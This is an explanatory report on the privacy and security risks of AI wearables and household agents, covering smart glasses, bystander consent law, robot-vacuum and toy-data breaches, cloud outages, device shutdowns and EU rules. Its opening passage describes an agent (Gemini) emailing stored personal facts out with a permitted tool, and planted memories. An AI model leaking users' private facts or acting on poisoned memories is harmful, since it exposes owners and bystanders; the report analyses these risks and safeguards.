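An agent has to read a conversation to summarise it. New America's *AI Agents and Memory* points out that encryption ends once the data reaches the agent, which needs plain text to work with. Confidential computing keeps Amazon's staff and hackers away from that text, but the agent itself is allowed to read it.

In the case of the Gemini emails, Gemini looked up the facts and sent them out with a tool it was allowed to use. Encrypting its memory would have made no difference, because nobody broke into the account or read its storage. Encryption also wouldn't stop a Bee connected to its owner's Gmail from disclosing facts in the same way, or an Echo from reading out yesterday's meeting in front of guests. Nor does it protect against planted memories, which are encrypted along with the genuine ones.

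When an audience member asked what would stop an agent from damaging the systems it can reach, Korshakov said he prefers to withhold dangerous abilities and confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated space where it can work freely. He said any changes it makes outside the sandbox should go through an intermediary. He also said that OpenClaw became less useful to him when he tightened its restrictions.

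For memories, such an intermediary could be a program that reads each outgoing email and holds back any stored fact that the owner didn't mention in the request. This check would have stopped many of Gemini's disclosures. It would also interrupt an owner who asks the agent to send a new dentist "my medical details", even though the memory is meant to save the owner from repeating those details.

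## What happens to the people around the user?

The buyer of a listening device controls its memory page and delete button, even though much of what the device stores comes from other people. A dinner guest can't open the host's Bee app to see what it noted about her. She can get away from the device by going home, but a partner lives with it, a small child doesn't know what it is, and a colleague may not dare to object.

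### Strangers and guests

Smart glasses at conversational distance pick up a stranger's face, voice and words, along with the time and usually the place. Most of the documented harm so far required little or no AI. A BBC investigation in January 2026 found dozens of male influencers who used Meta's Ray-Ban glasses to film women secretly while flirting with them, according to the National Law Review's *Smart Glasses and Privacy*. One of the women, Dilara, was 21 and was filmed on her lunch break. The video, which showed her phone number, reached 1.3 million views on TikTok, and strangers flooded her with calls and messages. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Pervert glasses’* (2026) describes a similar case, in which Gaby Luisa turned down a man outside a club in Arizona and later found the conversation on YouTube.

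Those men learned only what the women told or showed them, but software can also identify a stranger by name. MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2026) recounts that in 2024, two Harvard students combined Ray-Ban Meta glasses with the face-search service PimEyes and identified strangers on the Boston subway. According to nextpit's *Minority Report in Real Life*, their system also displayed home addresses. An agent like VisionClaw, which already searches the web and writes emails, could in principle then look up the stranger's employer and draft a message. This is an inference, since the students' demonstration ended with identification.

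Meta has worked on its own face-recognition feature, called Name Tag. WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* reported in 2026 that core parts of it had been in the glasses' companion app since January, though Meta had not switched the feature on. People had downloaded the app more than 50 million times. According to The Next Web, the code turned faces into biometric signatures (measurements that software can compare) and stored unrecognised faces locally. Meta removed the code one day after WIRED's report, denied that the timing was related, and said it had not decided whether to offer face recognition.

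Storing signatures locally keeps them off Meta's servers, but a passer-by who has never used a Meta product would still have had a signature on a stranger's device, with no way to find out or refuse.

### Does anyone notice the recording light?

A stranger has to notice the recording before they can walk away or ask the wearer to stop. Meta's glasses have a white light that blinks while they record. Meta's *Privacy, built in every pair* advertises it as "a light you can't miss" and says it is visible even by day.

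Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, surveyed 293 people in China as potential bystanders and 232 as current or potential wearers of smart glasses. Only 41.3% of the bystanders and 35.3% of the wearers considered the glasses' indicator lights sufficient. About four in ten bystanders said the lights were too small and easy to overlook, and nearly as many said they can't be seen in bright surroundings or don't make sense to people unfamiliar with the glasses. Among bystanders, 71.7% wanted a sound as well.

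The real situation may be worse than these figures suggest. Before asking their questions, the researchers showed all participants photographs of where the light sits and explained its signals, but a stranger in a shop gets no such explanation. The sample is also limited, because the bystanders came from university mailing lists, over 80% of participants had a degree, and fewer than a quarter of the "wearers" had ever used camera glasses.

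The survey also measured opinions, not whether people notice a light. To measure that, researchers would have to film people and then ask whether they noticed the light, and no published study of smart glasses appears to have done this. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a research review, notes that one two-week diary study collected wearers' accounts of how bystanders reacted, but no detection rates.

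The closest thing to a test is an informal one by Brian X. Chen of the New York Times, who took 200 photos and videos in public with an earlier model, on trains and hiking trails and in parks. Nobody looked at the light or confronted him, according to Pixel Envy's *Meta’s Ray-Bans Are Alarming for Privacy in Private Spaces, Not in Public*. Some people may have noticed but kept quiet because, as Chen writes, commenting on a stranger's glasses would be rude.

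Wearers can also disable or cover the light. Some pay people to drill it out, the Los Angeles Times reports. Meta's glasses don't film if the light is covered, but until August 2026 they checked only at the start of a recording, so a wearer could cover it afterward. Android Authority's *Meta fixes distressingly obvious smart glasses recording LED loophole* (2026) describes the fix that Meta then began to release. Meta has also removed online listings by people offering to disable the light, according to Fortune (2026).

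Agents create a further gap in what the light covers. Meta says it signals that the wearer is capturing content for the gallery, or taking a photo or video to save or share, but an agent can read a name badge or recognise a face without saving a picture. Meta's wording doesn't make clear whether the light blinks then. The question will matter more if the company sells the "super sensing" glasses it is developing, whose cameras and sensors would run all the time. Mark Zuckerberg has discussed whether the light should stay on throughout or be replaced by another indicator, according to bzh.life's *Meta хоче додати розпізнавання облич у свої розумні окуляри*, which relays reporting by the New York Times.

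### Partners and relatives

A device records far more about the people who share a home with it than about passers-by, including their sleep, illnesses, arguments and phone calls. The complaint in *Bartone v. Meta Platforms* describes a man who put his glasses on a bedside table and left the room. His partner came in and changed her clothes, unaware that the glasses were still recording. Workers in Kenya then received the footage for labelling, according to the National Law Review's summary.

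In a February 2026 investigation by the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, workers at Sama, a contractor that labelled footage to train Meta's AI, said they had seen people naked, in bathrooms and having sex. No court has ruled on the complaint. Meta replied that footage stays on the user's device unless the user shares it, and that contractors sometimes review what people share with Meta AI, after steps to filter it and reduce identifying details. Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026) reports that Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the investigation.

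Even if Meta's description is accurate, a user who chooses to share also decides what happens to a partner's image, and the woman in the complaint had not agreed to anything.

That recording was apparently an accident, but a controlling partner could make one deliberately. The New York Times reported in 2018 that abusers were using remotely operated thermostats, locks and lights against their partners, long before these devices had agents. A searchable memory would make monitoring easier, because the owner could ask "Has she mentioned a lawyer?" instead of listening to days of audio. An agent with tool access could then check the shared calendar, read the answer aloud or lock a door. This combination is plausible but not a documented pattern, as the best-known cases with AI glasses involve strangers.

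A user's partner usually knows about the device and can see its light across a table, but refusing to be recorded is harder. Refusing may mean an argument over every conversation, and the person who controls the account also controls the settings and what stays in memory.

### Children

A device can record a child's school, daily route, friends' names and medical condition from remarks at breakfast. A household agent can also act on children's requests, so a six-year-old's request may lead to a purchase. A child that young can't understand what a device's indicator light means, let alone judge the consequences of a record that may be kept for years. Parents can refuse on the child's behalf, but only in places where they know there is a device.

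In the most serious allegation, witnesses said that a man filmed children at a Boston spray pool in August 2026 with a phone and camera sunglasses, and followed a family who had been changing their children behind towels. Other people at the pool noticed his behaviour and stepped in. According to SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026), he faces 69 further charges and has pleaded not guilty, and nothing has been proved in court. Because he allegedly also used a phone, the case doesn't show that the glasses made the alleged offence possible, though parents can spot a raised phone more easily than camera glasses.

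### Colleagues

A device worn to work picks up colleagues' opinions about the boss, plans to leave and reasons for sick days, along with work discussions. Bee Pro can draft follow-up emails from such conversations. bzh.life reports that Meta's planned always-on glasses could remind the wearer of a task when they see a particular colleague. This would require the glasses to recognise the colleague's face.

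Coworkers may find it hardest to object to being recorded. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 35% of bystanders said they would simply accept smart-glasses recording in a meeting room, compared with 10% to 15% in most other settings. The researchers suggest that workplace dynamics discourage resistance. Respondents were predicting their reactions to imagined scenes, so real employees might object more or less often.

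Wearers feel the awkwardness too. Eadicicco, a journalist, is used to asking for permission to record but found it strange to ask a co-worker before a one-to-one meeting. If an employer hands out the devices, the person asked would find it hard to refuse. Zuckerberg has said that people without AI glasses may be at a "significant cognitive disadvantage", and such claims could also pressure employees to wear them.

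### A dinner recorded by a bracelet

Recording law developed around tape recorders and tapped telephones. To see how it applies to wearables, suppose Maria starts recording with her bracelet before a dinner for three friends and tells nobody. Her device transcribes the conversation, deletes the audio and notes that Tom, a guest, is taking antidepressants. The next morning, her agent suggests emailing him the address of a clinic.

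Under United States federal law and the law of most states, Maria may record a conversation if at least one participant consents, and her own consent counts if she is taking part. But if she leaves the bracelet recording on the table while she spends ten minutes in the kitchen, she is no longer part of the conversation, and none of the remaining participants has consented. Even with one participant's consent, federal law prohibits recording a conversation in order to commit a crime or a civil wrong.

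California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to being recorded. A conversation in Maria's flat probably counts as confidential, but one in a crowded restaurant may not, because the guests could expect others to overhear. If she announces the recording at the start, those who stay and talk have probably consented, but a friend who arrives an hour later has not.

Illinois also requires everyone's consent to record a private conversation, but its eavesdropping offence applies to secret recording. A court might have to decide whether a bracelet with a small light records secretly. A second Illinois law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act, requires a written release before a company or individual collects a voiceprint, a measurement of a voice that can identify the speaker. An ordinary recording is not a voiceprint, but software that learns to tell Tom from the other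 guests may create one. If it did so without his written release, Tom could sue for $1,000, or for $5,000 if the violation was intentional or reckless. He would first have to find out how the software works, which he couldn't do by looking at the bracelet.

People are already suing over software that takes notes in online meetings. In *Brewer v. Otter.ai*, filed in California in August 2025, a man without an Otter account alleges that Otter's note-taker recorded his meeting and that the company used such conversations to train its AI. In *Cruz v. Fireflies.AI*, filed in Illinois that December, the plaintiff alleges that another note-taker made a voiceprint of a meeting participant without written consent. If such claims succeed, Tom might have a case against the bracelet's maker as well as against Maria.

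Much depends on whether courts treat the company as Maria's tool or as an extra listener. To decide this, some California judges have asked whether a software provider could use a conversation for its own purposes. Amazon could point to Bee's confidential computing, which is meant to keep its staff from reading anything. Deleting the audio probably helps less, because these laws concern the act of capturing a conversation, and a transcript of what Tom said remains.

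Even the wearer may not have consented to a recording. In *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says*, Varona (2026) describes a user who alleges that his Meta glasses recorded conversations although he had not spoken the trigger words. If so, the one-party consent rule might not protect the recordings, because nobody present had agreed to them.

None of these consent rules directly covers what the agent does with a recording. If Maria recorded Tom lawfully, they don't stop her agent from using his remark in an email.

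### The same dinner in the European Union

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, doesn't apply to a person's purely personal or household activity, which would probably include Maria's dinner at home. The European Data Protection Board, made up of the EU's privacy regulators, discusses comparable cases in its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026). Sharing a video only with family or friends would be exempt, but posting it on a public social media account would not, according to A&O Shearman's *European Data Protection Board (EDPB) Releases Smart Glasses Statement* (2026). The board's statement is about glasses, so applying it to a bracelet is an inference. The statement isn't legally binding, but it is meant to guide assessments of compliance.

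The exemption narrows once Maria goes out. In its 2014 Ryneš judgment, the EU's Court of Justice considered a Czech homeowner who had put a camera under his roof after attacks on his house. The camera recorded his own entrance, the footpath and the entrance of the house opposite. The court held that filming public space in this way was not a purely personal activity, even though he did it to protect his family and property.

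A bracelet that picks up the next table in a restaurant seems closer to Ryneš's camera than to a family photo album. But his camera was fixed and ran continuously, while Maria's device is portable and she switches it on for one meal, so a court could decide differently. Her recording could still be legal without the exemption, but she would need a legal basis. Ryneš's wish to protect his home could have served as one. A wearer has less to rely on, because the EDPB does not accept a general concern for one's safety as a reason to film people constantly in public, according to Dawn.fi's *EU:n tietosuojaviranomaisilta linjaus älylaseista* (2026).

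If one of the guests were a client and Maria wanted the notes for work, the exemption would not apply even at home. Colleagues therefore have clearer rights under the GDPR than friends. Other laws still protect friends. In Germany, for example, secretly recording someone's private words can be a crime even in a living room.

An exemption for Maria wouldn't cover the companies behind the bracelet. The GDPR places most duties on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to process the data. That may be the user, the maker or the provider of a linked service. The EDPB's example of a controller is an AI provider that analyses the camera feed to answer a user's question. The EDPB also considers consent obtained after a recording invalid, so a company couldn't make the dinner recording lawful by asking Tom for consent the next day. Using the conversation to train AI would be especially hard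 to justify, because guests would not expect it.

Meta and its partner EssilorLuxottica, which owns Ray-Ban, contest this responsibility in court. On 26 November 2026, Dutch consumer and digital rights groups asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of the glasses until Meta prevents covert recording. The court is due to rule by 24 December. HeadTopics' *Dutch Groups Sue Meta to Halt Smart Glasses Sales Over Privacy Violations* reports that Meta's lawyer argued a maker can't answer for every deliberate misuse. EssilorLuxottica said it doesn't process the footage or have access to it.

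Lack of access to the data is not a complete defence, since the Court of Justice has held that an organisation can be a controller without seeing it. Meta's argument is stronger for a man who drills out the light than for a customer who uses the glasses as advertised. Germany's consumer federation has sued over the advertised use, claiming that Meta's sales page doesn't warn buyers that they are liable for the data of the people they film, according to Presse Augsburg's *Vzbv klagt gegen Meta und Ray-Ban wegen Kamerabrillen*.

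### Memory aids, blind users and changing norms

The people who gain most from these devices may have few alternatives. Patients with amnesia recalled their days better with SenseCam, a wearable camera, and the EDPB lists spoken assistance and hazard warnings for disabled people among the uses of smart glasses. Face recognition could tell a blind person who is in a room, and MacRumors reports that Meta first planned to offer its Name Tag feature at a conference for the blind.

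Much of this benefit doesn't require identifying strangers. Glasses could recognise only friends and relatives who had enrolled their faces, which would be enough to tell a blind user that a sister has walked in. The software would still have to measure every face to find the sister's, but it could delete the other measurements immediately. A memory aid is harder to limit, because a patient may need to remember exactly what a visitor said.

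Meta's head of wearables, Alex Himel, argues that the alarm will pass. He says there was "also an uproar" over the first camera phones, according to Cybernews' *Dutch group sues Meta after it refuses to alter its "spy glasses"*. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, adds that glasses with a clearly visible light are easier to recognise as recording than a phone in use. That may be true of a phone lying on a table with its microphone on, but someone filming with a phone usually has to hold it up and point it.

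The survey by Wang and colleagues gives Himel's prediction little support. In the wearer group, people who were more familiar with camera glasses were less worried about privacy, but bystanders' concern was high regardless of how familiar they were with the glasses. The survey compared different people at one time, so it can't show how anyone's attitude will change over ten years.

Norms could also adapt in ways that Meta would not welcome. TechRadar's *‘These should never have got out of the lab’* (2026) recounts that businesses banned Google Glass, although its price and lack of everyday uses also contributed to its failure. Bystanders may instead change their own behavior. In a survey of US adults for the *2026 Smart Glasses Market Report and Adoption Statistics* (2026), people aged 18 to 29 were twice as likely as the general population to say that camera glasses had changed how they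 behave in public. If people stop objecting because they have learned to guard what they say, that is poor evidence that they are comfortable.

### What a bystander can verify

With most safeguards, bystanders have to trust the wearer, the maker or both. The table lists what they could check without access to the device.

| Safeguard | What a bystander can check | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
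| Recording light | That the device is recording, if they see the light and know its meaning | Whether a device with no light showing is recording |
| Sound or chime | That a recording has begun, if the place is quiet | Whether the device also listens silently |
| Deletion of audio | Nothing | Whether it happened, and what the remaining text contains |
| Confidential computing | Some facts about the server's software, with expert help | What the summary contains and whom the owner shows it to |
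| Alert on the bystander's phone | That a participating device is recording nearby | Whether other devices are recording |
| Physical camera shutter | That the camera can't see while it is closed | Whether the microphone is on |

When the recording light is on, bystanders can tell that the glasses are recording, but they can't assume the reverse when it is off, because the wearer may have disabled it. The EDPB wants manufacturers to fit bright lights that users can't bypass, and to make recording stop if someone covers the light. An unlit light would then be better evidence that compliant glasses aren't recording, though bystanders would still have to recognise the model to know that it complies.

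People nearby can hear a sound without looking at the device. The Apple Watch chimes for Live Rewind, but not for Siri Recap, which takes in far more conversation. Meta's glasses make a faint click for photos, and Tom's Guide's *Smart glasses vs. regular glasses* warns that it is easy to miss in a busy place. A louder or repeated signal would work better but interrupt more conversations. Wang and colleagues also found this trade-off when they interviewed researchers and experienced users.

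Phone alerts, another EDPB proposal, would be quieter. But they would reach only people with a suitable phone, which excludes most small children, and every maker would have to take part. In Wang and colleagues' survey, 41.3% of bystanders favoured them but only 24.6% of wearers did. Wearers preferred to tell people themselves (59.7%). A spoken notice is free and lets a guest object before the recording starts, but it works only if the wearer remembers to give it.

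A physical shutter gives better assurance than an indicator light, because people can see that a closed shutter blocks the camera. Participants in earlier research summarised in *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* (2025) strongly preferred shutters to lights for this reason. Nobody can see whether a microphone is off, so the nearest equivalent for a listening bracelet is for the wearer to leave it in another room.

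## What happens when the maker is breached, goes offline or closes down?

A guest can ask Maria to leave her bracelet in another room, but neither of them controls the servers it depends on. A maker's devices typically share data servers, a login system, an AI model and a software update channel, so a fault in any of these can affect every customer at once.

Ordinary appliances mostly break one at a time. Suppose a company has sold 10,000 heaters, each with a 0.1% chance of breaking on any given day. About ten will break each day, and hardly ever more than 20, so a repair service can cope. If the heaters instead all depend on one server that fails on 0.1% of days, the average is still ten a day. But the failures now all come on about one day in 1,000, when 10,000 homes lose their heating together.

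### Robot vacuums and a missing permission check

In early 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the robot communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the token (a digital key) that identified him as its owner. According to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*, the same token gave him access to live camera feeds, microphones and maps from nearly 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries. A social media post put the number of devices above 10,000, which may include DJI's portable power stations, since they ran on the same servers.

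According to the drone news site DroneXL (2026), each Romo sends its messages to a central relay, which sorts them by topic, and the owner's app subscribes to that robot's topics. DJI's relay checked that a token was valid but not which topics its holder was allowed to read, so an app could subscribe to all of them. Azdoufal's app collected more than 100,000 messages in nine minutes. DJI had encrypted the connections, but encryption in transit doesn't stop someone the relay lets in from reading the messages. Stronger passwords wouldn't have protected the other owners either, because Azdoufal got in with his own token.

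DJI says it found the flaw itself in late January. It released a patch on 8 February, which missed some servers, and a second one on 10 February. A spokesperson told The Verge that the company had fixed the problem, shortly before Azdoufal demonstrated that thousands of vacuums were still sending him data. On 17 February at least one other flaw was still unfixed, and it was so serious that The Verge agreed not to describe it. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* calls the original issue fully resolved and reports no evidence that anyone misused the data. It also lists three security certifications for the Romo, but doesn't say whether the Romo received them before or after the flaw became known.

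A similar flaw in Shark vacuums exposed far more homes. A researcher who calls himself tokay0 extracted the digital certificate from one robot and found that he could use it to send commands to other Shark vacuums in the same region of Amazon's cloud. The commands ran with full control over the robots' software. According to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, he counted about 1.5 million serial numbers in one region over 24 hours, of which 673,816 responded to a probe. He took over only robots he had bought himself, so these figures don't show how many vacuums anyone attacked or how many he could have controlled.

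The researcher reported the flaw in Shark robot vacuums to their maker, SharkNinja, on 1 March. The company promised to give a completion date for the fix by 10 July but did not, and a few days later he published the method for exploiting the flaw. *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) dates the fix to 20 July, so the method was public for about a week before then. The fix required only a change to cloud permissions, with no new software on the robots.

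### Fifty thousand conversations with a toy

Stored conversations can expose a household's past, whereas a live camera feed shows a home only while someone is watching. In January 2026 researchers found that Bondu, which makes AI stuffed animals that chat with children, had left a web console open to anyone with a Gmail account. HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids* reports that the console contained over 50,000 transcripts, along with names, birth dates and family details. The number of children affected was presumably smaller, since the figure counts conversations. Bondu quickly shut the console and said it had found no evidence of misuse beyond the researchers' own access.

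According to dev.ua, the console held essentially every conversation the toys had ever had, except those someone had deleted manually, so deletion protected only the families who had done it beforehand.

A wearable agent's persistent memory would give an intruder a longer record. Bee's engineer estimates that a wearer produces 20,000 words a day, or about seven million a year. An intruder who would never read all of that could use an AI model to search it for evidence of an affair or an illness, or for the dates of a holiday. If confidential computing works as Amazon describes, it would prevent staff and intruders from seeing Bee's transcripts through a console like Bondu's.

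Tool access makes a breach more dangerous. When an owner connects Gmail to an agent, Google issues a token that lets the agent's software into the account without the password. If the maker keeps these tokens on its servers, an intruder who copies them may be able to read customers' email, or send email in their names, until someone cancels the tokens. A server flaw could expose every connected account at once, while prompt injection usually has to reach each victim's agent separately. The reports on DJI, Shark and Bondu describe no token theft, but the kind of missing permission check that lets a stranger steer a vacuum could let a stranger unlock the door if it occurred in a household agent.

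### Beds that stayed hot

On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services, which rents computing to other companies, disrupted thousands of apps and websites. Owners of Ring doorbells and Alexa speakers said their devices had stopped working, according to OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (2025). The outage also affected Eight Sleep's beds, which heat, cool and tilt the sleeper. Some had their heat turned all the way up, others stayed in a sitting position, and one woman unplugged hers, according to 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People's $2,700 Smartbeds*.

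During an AWS outage, Eight Sleep's beds kept whatever setting was last active, according to an entry in the AI Incident Database. *AWS outage reminds us why $2,449 Internet-dependent beds are a bad idea* explains that the beds' temperature buttons worked only with an internet connection. Amazon deployed fixes over the course of the day. Eight Sleep told one owner that it had no offline mode yet but was working on one. There seems to be no public count of the beds affected.

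Eight Sleep had designed the heater and motor controls to go through a remote server, even though both parts were in the bedroom and turning a heater down doesn't require one.

An agent would leave unfinished tasks as well as frozen settings. If a household agent unlocks the door for a plumber at ten and is due to lock it at eleven, but the server fails at half past ten, the door stays unlocked. A delayed "unlock" command could also go through at three in the afternoon, when nobody is home. Designers can stop late commands from running by giving each one an expiry time. They also need to choose a safe state for each device, since a heater should probably switch off when it loses contact but a freezer should keep running.

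An outage would most affect the people who rely heavily on a device. For example, a blind person could be halfway down a staircase when the glasses that describe the way ahead stop working.

### A new model overnight

A maker can replace the model on its servers without changing anything in the home. The same speaker, with the same memories and permissions, may then behave differently. After Google moved from its older assistant to Gemini, for example, some customers had trouble with lights and timers. The consequences could be worse for an agent that spends money. If its memory contains the note "don't ask about milk", the old model might apply this only to milk and the new one to groceries in general.

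If a million speakers each handle ten requests a day, an update that raises the error rate from 1% to 2% causes 100,000 extra errors a day. Each owner gets only one more error every ten days on average, which is hard to distinguish from bad luck, so the maker is in a much better position to notice.

Releasing the update to 1% of customers first would limit the extra errors to about 1,000 a day, and keeping the old model available would let the maker switch back. This works only if the maker can recognise the errors. A wrong purchase may show up as a return, but a reminder the device failed to give leaves little trace in the data.

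### Ten days' notice from Humane

In February 2025 HP agreed to pay $116 million for Humane's technology and patents, but it didn't take over the AI Pin business. Humane gave owners ten days' notice, The Decoder reported, before the pins lost calling, messaging, AI answers and cloud storage on 28 February. Humane said in its FAQ, quoted in Willison (2025), that owners could still use "offline features like battery level".

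Wareable reported that Humane had sold around 10,000 pins by August 2024. Humane gave refunds only to customers still within 90 days of shipment. Someone who bought a pin at launch for $699 and paid the $24 monthly fee throughout would have spent about $950 for ten and a half months of use, or about $90 a month.

Biometric Update's *Humane is bricking AI Pins following $116M HP buyout* reports that Humane promised to permanently delete all customer data after the deadline and told owners to download anything they wanted to keep before then. No independent check of the deletion seems to be public.

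Any device that depends on the cloud can be shut down this way. Amazon disabled its Halo fitness band in 2023, according to EMARKETER. When the device runs an agent, the owner also loses the agent's memory, including what it had learned about their preferences. Someone who uses the device because their own memory is failing may not even be able to understand the notice within ten days.

### New owners for old recordings

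When Meta bought Limitless in December 2025, the pendants kept working for most customers. The start-up's chief executive promised in *Limitless has been acquired by Meta* (Siroker, 2025) to support them throughout 2026 and dropped the subscription fee. Customers who wanted to continue had to accept a new privacy policy and new terms. They could also export or delete their data.

Siroker assured everyone that their data would "remain safe", but he didn't say in his announcement whether Meta may use recordings from before the sale, for instance to train its models. The announcement also doesn't commit Meta to anything after 2026.

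Service ended on 5 December for customers in the European Union, the United Kingdom and five other countries. They had until 19 December to download their data before Limitless deleted their accounts. They lost a working device, but the company promised to delete its copy of their conversations. Customers elsewhere kept a working device and had to decide whether Meta should have their recordings. The friends and colleagues in those recordings had no such choice and probably never heard about the sale.

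Amazon's purchase of Bee raised a similar question. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Amazon promised users more control but did not say it would keep Bee's policy of not storing audio. Amazon says it has kept the policy in the devices it sells now. Neither company seems to have explained publicly what happened to the transcripts that Bee's customers had stored before the deal. People who bought the note-taking bracelet when Bee was a small start-up can now choose to link it to Amazon's shop and let their conversations shape what Amazon recommends to them.

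### What would have limited the damage

The Shark vacuums had separate certificates, but the server accepted one robot's certificate for the others, so separate credentials alone were not enough to protect them. Edwin Shuttleworth of the security company Finite State, quoted by Rogerson, called this a failure of "authentication-versus-authorisation", meaning that the system established who was connecting but not what they were allowed to reach. Shared credentials are still a bad idea. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-78251* (2026), an entry in a Spanish database of security flaws, describes several DJI drone models with the same built-in login.

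A server has to tie each credential to one device and, for an agent, to one person's stored memory and accounts. An independent tester could check this cheaply by buying two devices and trying to access one with the other's credential.

Local operation would have let people turn down the heat in their beds. Locks, heating and timers can also work without a large model. According to Tom's Hardware, a series of robot vacuum breaches has raised interest in designs that work fully offline and keep maps and camera images off the maker's servers. In 2025, Bee hoped to build a wearable that processed data on the device, but its current devices still send speech to Amazon's servers.

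Keeping data in the home protects it less if the device still takes commands from outside. DJI advertised that the Romo stored its maps locally, yet Azdoufal could produce floor plans of strangers' homes. An attacker could have read maps and wifi passwords directly from a Shark vacuum. One advantage of central servers is that both companies could fix their flaws without asking owners to do anything. Many owners of offline vacuums would never install a fix if they had to do it by hand.

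Owners can limit some of the damage by revoking the agent's permissions. Google issues the token that gives an agent access to a Gmail account, so the owner can cancel it with Google even if the device's maker is offline or bankrupt. This stops further access but can't retrieve emails that an intruder has already copied. The owner also has to know about the breach, and SharkNinja had posted nothing about its flaw by 16 July. Permissions that expire after, say, 90 days would protect people who forget to revoke them, but the agent would sometimes stop working until its owner renewed them. If one company makes both the agent and the lock, there may be no other company that can cancel the agent's access, so the owner needs a way to disconnect the lock by hand and a key that still opens it.

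A stated support period would let buyers compare devices before they pay. Limitless customers learned how long theirs would be supported only when the company was sold. But a start-up that runs out of money can't keep its servers running, even if it promised to. Setting money aside in advance would make the promise more credible, as would a commitment to publish the software so that others could run the service. Either would raise costs, and an acquirer like HP may object to giving away technology it has just paid for. The promise would also have to cover security fixes, since a device that still works but no longer gets them may be riskier than one that has stopped working.

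When a company closes, ten or fourteen days is a short time for anyone who is ill or travelling to export their data. The company could instead stop all processing and keep the encrypted records for several months, then delete them if the owner hasn't responded. But longer storage leaves more time for a breach, and somebody has to pay for it. Exporting may also put years of other people's remarks on an unprotected laptop. Deleting the transcripts doesn't cancel the tokens that give access to customers' inboxes and calendars, so the company would have to revoke those separately.

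## What do existing laws require of these devices?

When Humane shut down its AI Pin service, it gave owners ten days' notice. From 11 December 2027, a device maker that closes will have to warn the authorities and its users in the European Union beforehand. The law sets no minimum notice, so ten days might still be enough. From the same day, makers will also have to provide security updates for a minimum period. The table shows which rules apply on 4 December 2026.

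| Rules | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; most others from 11 December 2027 |
| EU radio-equipment security rules | In force since 1 August 2025 |
| EU Data Act | In force since 12 September 2025; built-in data access for products that reach the market after 12 September 2026 |
| EU AI Act | First bans since 2 February 2025; transparency duties since 2 August 2026; high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
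| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, so none yet |
| UK connected-product security rules | In force since 29 April 2024 |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | In force; no general federal security standard for consumer devices |
| China's rules on human-like AI services | In force since 15 July 2026 |

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to hardware and software that connect to a device or network, including bracelets, speakers and their phone apps. It also applies to server software if the maker is responsible for its design and the product needs it for one of its functions, as with a bracelet maker's own transcription server.

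The act is less clear about AI models that another company runs on its own servers. It doesn't cover cloud services developed outside the device maker's responsibility, but it requires the maker to ensure that third-party components don't compromise the product's security. A model reached over the internet may or may not count as such a component. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that the European Commission's non-binding guidance, published on 27 July 2026, places software that runs remotely mostly outside the act. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard adds that the act does cover an app installed on a phone. The act could therefore cover an assistant that comes with a bracelet but not the same assistant opened in a browser.

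From December 2027, makers must limit data collection to what the product needs, control access, log relevant activity and let users permanently delete their data, where these duties are relevant to the product's risks. They must also fix security flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter, and tell buyers at the time of purchase when this support will end. Because the support covers security flaws, it doesn't clearly require makers to keep an agent's AI features running.

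Products that face a stricter check before sale include general-purpose home assistants, smart locks, security cameras, talking toys, and wearables that monitor health or are intended for children. Orrick notes that only a product's core function determines whether it faces this check. A fitness band that counts steps could therefore face a stricter check than a note-taking bracelet that can send email in its owner's name.

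An update can also make a device count as a new product if it changes the device's intended purpose or affects its compliance with the security requirements. An update that lets a note-taking bracelet send email might well qualify, but one that replaces its AI model might not, even if the bracelet then behaves differently, because its purpose stays the same.

The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* by Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page says that a maker that learns of an actively exploited flaw must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Severe incidents have the same first two deadlines, with a final report due a month later. The duties cover products already on the market,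 according to the law firm Jones Day (2026), and makers must also inform affected users.

However, a flaw counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor used it without the system owner's permission. The researcher who found the Shark vacuum flaw took over only robots he had bought himself, so his discovery alone would probably not have required a report under today's rules.

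### Radio equipment, data access and AI in the EU

Until December 2027, the EU's main security requirements for these devices come from its radio law. Wireless products that go online must not harm the network. Those that handle personal data must have safeguards for it, and this applies to wireless wearables even if they connect only through a phone. Online devices that let people transfer money must also protect against fraud, which could matter for a smart speaker that can make purchases. Makers must meet these requirements before sale, but the radio law doesn't require them to report incidents afterwards.

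The Data Act lets users obtain the data a connected product generates and have it passed to another company. It covers voice assistants to the extent that they interact with such a product. Maria, who owns the bracelet in the earlier dinner example, could ask for sensor readings and a record of when the microphone was on. The act generally leaves out recorded content and the conclusions a company draws from the data, so it may not give her the agent's guess that she is anxious. She could still request that under the GDPR, which entitles people to a copy of their personal data. The Data Act also exempts most products made by small companies, and many makers of AI wearables start out small.

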